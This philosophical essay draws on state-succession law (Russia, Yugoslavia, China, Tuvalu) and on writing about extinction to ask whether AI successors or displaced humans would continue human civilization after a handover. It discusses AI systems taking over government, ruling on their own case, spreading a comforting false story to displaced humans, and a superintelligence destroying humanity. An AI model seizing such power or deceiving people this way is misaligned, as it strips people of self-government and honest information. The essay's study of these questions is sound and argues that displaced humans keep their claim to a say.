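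Neither resolution addresses Belgrade's arguments about parliaments, embassies or treaties. The only reason given in either text is the Council's reminder that other states had not generally accepted the claim. The breakaway republics opposed the claim, and the Council had already imposed sanctions on Belgrade over the war in Bosnia.

Acceptance by others fits the outcomes for Russia, Belgrade and Pakistan better than size does. Size could explain why Russia succeeded and Belgrade failed, because Serbia and Montenegro had less than half of Yugoslavia's land and people. But Pakistan had continued with less than half its people, and nobody had disputed its claim. Size may still matter indirectly, since a claimant with most of the land and people probably finds acceptance easier to get.

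The Security Council's declaration that Yugoslavia had ceased to exist did not fully settle the matter. Belgrade refused to apply for UN membership, and the old Yugoslav flag kept flying at the UN for another eight years. A new government in Belgrade finally applied in 2000, and the UN admitted the country as a new member.

Czechoslovakia's breakup had the same result, without a dispute. Its federal parliament voted in November 1992 to dissolve the country at the end of the year. The Czech Republic had the old capital and about two thirds of the population, a larger share than Russia had of the Soviet Union's. It could have made a strong claim to continue Czechoslovakia, but it agreed with Slovakia that both would be successors. Both applied to the UN, which admitted them in January 1993.

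### Two governments, one China

China's case was different because nobody doubted that China still existed. After the Communists won the civil war in 1949, the government of the Republic of China withdrew to Taiwan but kept China's seat at the UN. The People's Republic governed the mainland and nearly all of China's people, and each government claimed to represent the whole country. In 1971, General Assembly Resolution 2758 recognised the People's Republic's representatives as the only legitimate ones (Inter Press Service, 2022).

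The UN General Assembly neither admitted a new state nor declared that an old one had ceased to exist. The UN Charter still lists the "Republic of China" and the Soviet Union among the Security Council's permanent members. CEPA's *Expelling Russia from the UN Security Council* explains that the UN uses a separate procedure, the checking of credentials, to decide who represents a member.

Beijing's best argument was that it controlled the mainland, but it had done so for 22 years before it won the UN vote. Its control hardly changed in that time, while dozens of newly independent countries joined the UN and many of them supported Beijing.

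The dependents case could lead to a dispute of this kind. If displaced humans are still members of the society that AI systems run, there may be only one civilization. The humans could then accept that it continues but deny that the AI systems have the right to speak for it.

### A state without land

Tuvalu, in the Pacific, has about 26 square kilometres of land. Scientists predict that by 2050 tides will cover half of the atoll where 60% of its people live, according to The Star's *Commonwealth leaders say sinking nations should keep their maritime boundaries* (2024). Tuvalu has been adding land, and in 2023 it declared in its constitution that the state will last forever. Australia recognised Tuvalu's permanent continuity in a treaty, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Concluding the Normative Synergy on State Continuity*.

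A state normally needs land. In a statement to the UN, the United Kingdom said the usual starting point is that a state has a defined territory with a population, a government in effective control, and independence in foreign relations, though other factors might matter too. If all of Tuvalu went under water and its people moved to Australia, it would have no territory and no population living in one place.

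In its July 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, considered several participants' argument that a state should be strongly presumed to continue even if it lost all its territory and its population was displaced. The Court replied in one sentence that the disappearance of one of an established state's constituent elements "would not necessarily entail the loss of its statehood".

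Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, points out that this can mean two things. The Court may only have repeated the conventional view that states are hard to extinguish. Somalia, for example, remained a state through years without a functioning central government. Or the Court may have accepted that a state can exist with neither land nor people, which would be a much bigger step.

Governments have since gone further than the Court. In May 2026 the General Assembly voted by 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, for a resolution that "affirms the continuity of statehood in the face of sea level rise". Belize, on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States, welcomed this as "essential legal certainty". The United Kingdom voted in favour but insisted that the resolution reflected the Court's opinion without developing it. In September world leaders approved a declaration on sea-level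 rise that presumes continued statehood, including UN membership. Anderson (2026), in *World Leaders Approve First UN Declaration On Sea Level Rise*, notes that the declaration is not legally binding, but Aitken (2026), in *The Landmark UN Declaration on Sea Level Rise*, says it represents an international consensus.

Agreement that states continue despite sea-level rise has come before agreement on why they do. EJIL: Talk!'s *The UN Declaration on Sea Level Rise* (2026) criticises the declaration for not justifying its presumption of continuity. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, does offer grounds in its *Final report of the Study Group on sea-level rise* (2025), including states' right to preserve their existence and peoples' right to determine their own future. It concludes that nobody can deprive a population of its continuing state without the population's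 consent.

That principle would help displaced humans, because under it a people's state doesn't lapse just because they have lost their land. It would help an archive less. Global Issues' *Tuvalu urges decisive global action as rising seas threaten its future* (2026) reports that Tuvalu is preserving its culture and history in digital form, but if every Tuvaluan died, the files would have no right to determine their own future. AI successors could claim that right, but they would first have to establish that they are a people and not an archive.

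Still, Tuvalu is a weaker precedent for the dependents case than it may seem. The Court spoke of losing only one element of statehood. Tuvaluans in Sydney could still elect a government that signed treaties and sold fishing licences. Scattered dependents would keep only the population, without territory, government or independence. The enclave case is much closer to an ordinary small state.

### Does the law follow Nozick?

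| Case | Who claimed to continue the state? | Outcome | What seems to have decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Russia | Russia continued it | Consent of the other republics, helped by Russia's size |
| Yugoslavia | Serbia and Montenegro | Neither they nor the others did | Refusal by other states |
| Czechoslovakia | Nobody | Neither part did | Agreement between the two parts |
| China | Two governments | The state continued under Beijing's representatives | Control of the mainland, and a majority in the Assembly |
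| Tuvalu | Tuvalu | Most states presume it will continue | Wide support and no rival |

Parts of this record resemble Nozick's closest-continuer theory. Russia was by far the closest continuer of the Soviet Union. Tuvalu could change a great deal and still count as Tuvalu, partly because nobody else claims to be Tuvalu. Nozick's three philosophers in Istanbul were likewise close enough to be the Vienna Circle as long as they seemed to have no rival.

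The Czech Republic was closer to Czechoslovakia than Slovakia was, at least in population, yet it gave up its claim to continue that state. Nozick's theory has no room for this, because it bases identity on closeness, which a claimant can't renounce. A patient who wakes from an operation can't become a new person by agreeing with someone else that she is one. But an heir can renounce a title, or rivals can agree to retire it. Legal continuity therefore fits Noonan's account better, on which rivals affect who holds a name without changing anyone's history. One could add consent to Nozick's dimensions of closeness, but it doesn't measure how much of the old state a claimant carries on.

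The law comes closest to accepting both claimants through succession. Any number of states can succeed to parts of what the old one had, and Yugoslavia's successors eventually divided its property. This is like Parfit's view of division, on which most of what matters can pass to two people though neither is the original. The law has resisted treating two separate states as each fully the old one. Before the 1971 vote on China, the United States proposed seating both governments, with Beijing in the Security Council and Taipei still in the Assembly. Beijing rejected this, and the Assembly never voted on it.

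Germany is an intermediate case. In 1973 West Germany's constitutional court held that West Germany was the same state as the German Reich, not its successor, though only "partially identical" with it in territory. Hobbes had described the half-repaired ship in much the same way. But the court did not hold that East Germany was also the Reich, so even here there were not two full continuers.

Under these precedents, an enclave of surviving humans and the AI successors could share the inheritance as two successors, or they could agree that one of them continued human civilization. The Yugoslav case suggests that even a claimant with most of the old offices may fail if the others object.

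### Who would judge?

That last point depends on outsiders whose objections count. Belgrade's claim to continue Yugoslavia failed because some 150 states with no such claim of their own could reject it. If human civilization split, there would be no such outsiders, because every court, assembly and expert panel would belong to one or both of the claimants.

The stronger claimant might also run the institutions that decide. If AI systems staffed the courts, drafted the resolutions and held most of the seats in whatever replaced the UN, the AI successors would be ruling on their own case. States have faced a milder version of this problem at the UN. Admitting a new member requires a recommendation from the Security Council, where Russia has had a veto since it took the Soviet seat. People who want to remove Russia have therefore looked to the General Assembly's credentials procedure, which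 no state can veto. In the AI scenario, the humans who depended on the AI systems would have no second body to turn to.

Dependents might not even be able to object. In 1991 the silence of the UN's other members could reasonably be taken as consent, because each had a government that could have protested. Dependents have no government, so if the AI successors announced that they were human civilization and heard no protest, the silence would not show consent. An enclave could at least send a letter, as Djokic did, although its rival would be the one to reply.

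Even impartial states wanted to keep embassies open and treaties in force, not to discover a hidden fact about identity. If nobody had continued the Soviet Union, the Security Council would have had an empty permanent seat and no agreed way under the Charter to fill it. Those were good reasons to accept Russia's claim, but they don't show that Russia was more truly the Soviet Union than Serbia and Montenegro were Yugoslavia. An AI government could have equally practical reasons for claiming continuity, such as keeping old contracts valid, but a court that accepted them would settle only a legal question.

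One relatively fair arrangement would be for humans to settle the succession before a handover, while they still held the offices, much as Czechoslovakia's parliament settled that country's succession while it still represented both halves. After a split, each side could appoint half of a tribunal, but equal numbers wouldn't guarantee equal influence if the human judges relied on AI systems for their evidence and translations. A ruling would be most persuasive if it went against the judges' own side. If a court of AI judges found that a small human enclave was human civilization and the AI successors were not, it would be hard to attribute the verdict to self-interest.

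## What depends on the answer?

Even if humans and AI systems both accepted a ruling on which of them was human civilization, the answers to most related questions would still depend on other facts. Many people would expect the ruling to also settle whether the handover had been a catastrophe, who inherits what the old civilization left behind, and whether the outcome is good.

### Has there been a catastrophe?

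In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) distinguishes a narrow and a broad meaning of "human extinction". In the narrow sense, it means that *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever. In the broad sense, "human" also includes our successors, even if they are machines, so *Homo sapiens* could disappear without human extinction.

As long as displaced humans survive, nobody has gone extinct under either meaning. The two meanings give different answers only once the last human dies.

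An existential catastrophe is a wider idea, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Are existential risks just about humanity?* reports that Ord wants "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could bring "Earth-originating intelligent life" to an early end, or drastically and permanently damage its chances of a desirable future. He saw no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species match what we have reason to value.

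Under Bostrom's definition, AI successors are intelligent life from Earth if they count as life at all, so the test is whether their future would be desirable. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* contrasts this with the simpler definition of an existential risk as a threat to our species. A census could show whether the species had survived, but judging whether a future is desirable requires a view about what is good. Under Ord's definition, it also matters whether the successors respond to moral reasons. If they don't, humanity's potential lies only with the displaced humans, who have lost most of it if they live as dependents.

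Neither philosopher asks which society continues human civilization. In Ord's view, moral agents that we created could count as humanity even if they ignored everything in human culture.

Under Sienicki and Sienicki's stricter test, permanent disempowerment is itself an existential outcome, so the dependents case qualifies if the humans can never regain control. Kulveit and colleagues likewise think that losing the ability to direct resources toward human ends would be an enormous loss, even if living standards never fell.

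The enclave case is harder because the test concerns influence over *civilization's* long-term course. The enclave's people still steer civilization if the enclave counts as human civilization, but they have lost nearly all their influence over it if the AI successors do. The verdict here would depend on which group is called human civilization. It shouldn't, because the enclave has the same parliament, land, laws and prospects under either description. It would be better to ask what its people can protect, for instance whether they could stop the AI successors from damming their river.

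| What would count as the catastrophe? | Dependents case | Enclave case |
|---|---|---|
| Our species disappears (Torres, narrow meaning) | No | No |
| Our species and all its successors disappear (Torres, broad meaning) | No | No |
| Earth-originating intelligent life loses its potential for a desirable future (Bostrom) | Depends mostly on what the AI successors do | Depends mostly on what the AI successors do |
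| Humanity, including new moral agents, loses its long-term potential (Ord) | Probably, unless the AI successors are moral agents with a good future | Less clear, because the enclave keeps some potential of its own |
| Humans permanently lose influence over civilization's course (Sienicki and Sienicki) | Yes, if they can't regain it | Depends on which society we call civilization |

Sienicki and Sienicki classify human extinction as existential because they assume that humanity's prospects would end with the species. They write that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects would have to define continuity and revise the classification.

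People also disagree about why extinction would be bad. Torres recounts Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second destroys the whole future. A peaceful handover to AI kills nobody, but it could also destroy the whole future if humans never shaped events again and the AI successors did nothing worthwhile.

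*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) calls views like Parfit's "further-loss" views. On rival "equivalence" views, extinction is bad only because of how it happens, for example because people suffer and die early. Someone who applied the same reasoning to a handover would judge it only by what it did to people, and would not count the end of their civilization as a further loss.

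### Who inherits?

Most property belongs to particular people and firms, not to a civilization. If a displaced woman owns a house and some shares, they are hers whichever society counts as continuing human civilization. The danger is that nobody will enforce her rights. Kulveit and colleagues point out that societies have seized property and revoked rights before, and an AI-run state would lose less by doing so because it wouldn't need its people. Kulveit and colleagues also mention that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. Such systems could grow rich by trading, without inheriting anything.

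Whether AI successors would continue human civilization seems to matter more for property that belongs to humanity as a whole. For example, the UN's convention on the law of the sea declares the minerals of the deep seabed the "common heritage of mankind". AI successors might argue that they are now mankind and deserve a share, but a court would presumably consider what the governments that wrote the convention meant by "mankind", which was people. AI successors could therefore continue human civilization without being mankind in this sense.

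Debts need not follow the title either. Aristotle separated the question of whether a state remains the same from the question of whether it should pay its debts, and Yugoslavia's successors divided its property although none of them continued it. A fair rule would be that whoever takes an asset also takes the burdens attached to it. If AI successors run the old nuclear power stations, they should guard the old waste, even if the enclave is what continues human civilization. If the enclave keeps the gold reserves, it should help repay the old government's lenders.

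The dead also leave unfinished projects. Torres lists as an open question about extinction whether we have obligations to past people that require our species to survive. The answer may depend on the project. A doctor who spent her life fighting malaria to save lives would have little reason to mind if AI systems finished the job, though the job has a point only while there are people who could catch malaria. A man who spent his life recording the songs of a dying language probably hoped that his own people would sing them again. AI systems could sing every song perfectly without fulfilling that hope, but a few dependent humans could begin to fulfill it by learning the songs.

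### Insurance against losing what matters

AI successors might preserve some of the value that would be lost if humans died out. *Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024) starts from the idea that sentient life on Earth may be the only thing in the universe that is valuable for its own sake, and that humans may contribute most of this value. It argues that if climate change or an incurable virus were slowly wiping us out, we should try to pass some of this value on.

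Lavazza and Vilaça propose humanoid robots, many of them copies of particular people. Each copy would learn a person's voice, habits and tastes, and take in that person's memories as stories, pictures, sounds and smells. Their model is Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. In the novel, a mother wants Klara to replace her daughter if the girl dies. Lavazza and Vilaça would have an algorithm choose which people to copy and which traits to keep, because they doubt that a majority vote could settle these questions.

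They admit that the robots would probably not be conscious as we are. But the robots could still treat each other well and add to knowledge. They might even restart life from chemicals and guide its evolution toward beings like us. So extinction with artificial heirs would destroy only part of the value that humans contribute, while extinction without them would destroy all of it.

In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler describes creating AI successors as insurance against human extinction and asks what value they would have. He thinks few of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even if the sleepwalker wrote an ambitious novel, and fewer still if nobody would ever consciously read it. A world of unconscious systems that kept getting better at science and art would have doubtful value for the same reason. The case would be much stronger if the robots were conscious, and Erler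 suggests reading the proposal as a reason to work on making them conscious. He also raises the worry that the money would be better spent on preventing extinction, though he thinks it fair to reply that planning only for success would be irresponsible.

The answer matters for deciding what to do if people are dying out. AI successors would be a kind of insurance against extinction, and if some people survive at the margins, the loss being insured against has not happened. The insurance therefore gives the successors no reason to take over while those people are alive. Lavazza and Vilaça mention making some successors in advance and keeping them ready for a sudden disaster, which is a reason to keep robots in storage but not to let them govern.

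A defender might answer that stored robots could fail when we needed them, and that an AI society already in operation would be more reliable. We would then have to compare this benefit with what living humans would lose. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that humans will die out, and that AI successors would then save 30% of the value at stake. The expected benefit of the policy is 3% of that value. If having the AI society in place deprives living humans of self-government, and this loss amounts to 20% of the value, the loss is more than six times the expected benefit. The policy would break even if the chance of extinction were about 67%, or if the chance of humans losing their self-government were only 15%. Someone who thinks that comfortable dependents lose almost nothing would estimate a much smaller loss.

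A human enclave that grows its own food and trains its own doctors provides some insurance against the loss of civilization. It might survive a collapse of the AI society, and the AI society might survive a plague that killed everyone in the enclave. Humans who depend on the AI society provide no such insurance, because they would probably starve if the systems that feed them broke down.

Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that even a superintelligent AI that destroyed humanity might be a "super-successor", because humans had created and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and still had descendants, some good and some bad. Erler finds this unlikely. He expects such an AI to be an unconscious tool pursuing a badly chosen goal, for example by giving everyone cancer to find a cure quickly. Its origin in human civilization would be no comfort if it had kept nothing worth saving.

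### Humanity itself, or what it achieves?

In *Microbes, Natural Intelligence and Artificial Intelligence*, published in Scientific American, the astrophysicist Avi Loeb suggests that building our successors might be humanity's greatest achievement. He thinks we should not feel nostalgic about our origins. In his view, AI systems could outlast the stars, carry consciousness through space and promote our goals as if the systems were our children.

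Others count lives rather than achievements. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, reports that some philosophers explain the importance of preventing extinction by the number of flourishing lives that a long future could contain. Torres notes the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion people could live on Earth over the next ten million years. The lives of AI successors could count too if they can flourish, but successors that feel nothing would add no happy lives. Both points hold whether or not the successors continue human civilization.

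Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts this view with one on which humanity has final value (it is valuable for its own sake) and we should respond by sustaining it. Mogensen links Frick with philosophers who want to conserve valuable things that already exist. People who love an old oak don't usually think it is fine to cut it down if somebody plants a better tree. On this view, identity matters directly because a replacement is not the thing we valued.

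Finneron-Burns observes in *'Humanity'* that philosophers who write about extinction use the word "humanity" in many ways. If it means the species, the dependents preserve it as well as an enclave does. But if it means a shared way of life, with its own institutions and culture, people who want to conserve humanity have good reason to ask which society continues it.

Scheffler's *The Afterlife* (2012) explores how much we rely on other people living after us. In one of his imaginary disasters, an asteroid will destroy the world after your own death. In another, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, people stop having babies. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Death and the Afterlife*, he expects the result to be widespread "apathy, anomie, and despair". Nobody in the second story dies early, so we must be disturbed by the absence of new people. John Templeton Foundation's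 *The legacy paradox* quotes his conclusion that the existence of these future strangers matters more to us than our own survival and that of the people we love.

An AI society might make the infertile world less bleak for some people. A mathematician could hope AIs would prove her conjectures, but a man who builds playgrounds would get little comfort from AIs.

Displaced humans would still be having children, so neither of Scheffler's disasters would have happened. Testing the handover his way would require another story. Suppose everybody learns that in fifty years their grandchildren will be healthy and comfortable, while AI systems govern, do the research and write nearly all the books. A midwife might carry on as before, but a judge might wonder why she should train anyone to replace her. People would probably react less uniformly than in Scheffler's stories, because their feelings would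 depend largely on whether their own work had a future. The judge would hardly feel better if somebody told her that humans still counted as the ones continuing civilization.

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Panickssery defends a simple preference for her own kind. She would not have her relatives sterilised or killed so that smarter and kinder people could replace them, and she feels the same way about humanity. She can accept great change if it is extremely gradual and each generation produces and approves of the next. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over.

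Replacing officials with AI systems one job at a time would not meet her standard, because the AI systems would not be the officials' descendants. Humans who slowly altered themselves over many generations might meet it. Like Lavazza and Vilaça, though, she thinks it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor if extinction were almost inevitable.

One reader replied that he also has an inborn urge to hurt people who oppose him, and he works hard to suppress it. He is right that an inborn urge can be a bad reason to act. But most people still approve of loving their families after thinking about it, and few would say the same about cruelty. Panickssery's preference is a good reason to want our descendants to have a secure place in the future, but a weaker reason to deny a place to AI successors that don't threaten them.

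### What the displaced humans lose

A woman who can no longer vote, earn a living or understand the laws has lost the same things whether the AI successors or the surviving humans continue human civilization.

Contractualism supports this view. It holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In an earlier paper, *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four possible reasons why extinction would be wrong: millions of people would never be born, rational life and civilization would be lost, existing people would suffer or die, and people would experience psychological trauma. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two. These are harms to existing people, who can object to them, while a civilization has no complaint of its own. By the same reasoning, a handover should be judged by what it does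 to the displaced humans.

Continuity can still change what kind of wrong surviving humans suffer. If AI systems take over the old state and stop paying pensions, the state has broken its promise. If a machine society with no ties to that state invades and stops the payments, it has robbed the pensioners but broken no promise to them. The pensioners are equally poor in both cases, though many would resent the broken promise more.

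Psychological harm can depend on what people *believe* about continuity. Dependents who think their civilization has ended may grieve for it, while others may take comfort in thinking that the AI successors are carrying it on. The successors could therefore reduce the grief by spreading a comforting story, true or false, without giving up any power.

The best reply to this is that people may reasonably care whether the civilization that follows them is theirs, even if nobody is harmed if it isn't. A woman who has spent thirty years building up a village choir may care a great deal whether the choir that sings in the hall after her death is hers or a better, unrelated one. The philosopher Handfield argues that the strongest reasons to prolong the human species are personal in this way and will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects impartial reasons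 eventually to favour hastening its end. If such attachments can justify prolonging a species, they can also justify caring what happens to a civilization.

The later choir might be hers because she taught some of the singers, because they use her arrangements, or because they think of themselves as carrying on what she began. Each of these can be true to some degree, and of more than one choir, much as Parfit thought that what matters in survival could pass to two people. Likewise, someone who cares about descent can ask whose families are still there, and someone who cares about teaching can look at what the schools teach, without first deciding which society is human civilization.

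Which group counts as continuing human civilization would matter in itself to people who want this particular civilization to last. That wish is reasonable, but it can't justify taking the vote from displaced humans, because they have attachments too, and many of them would want a future in which they still had a say.
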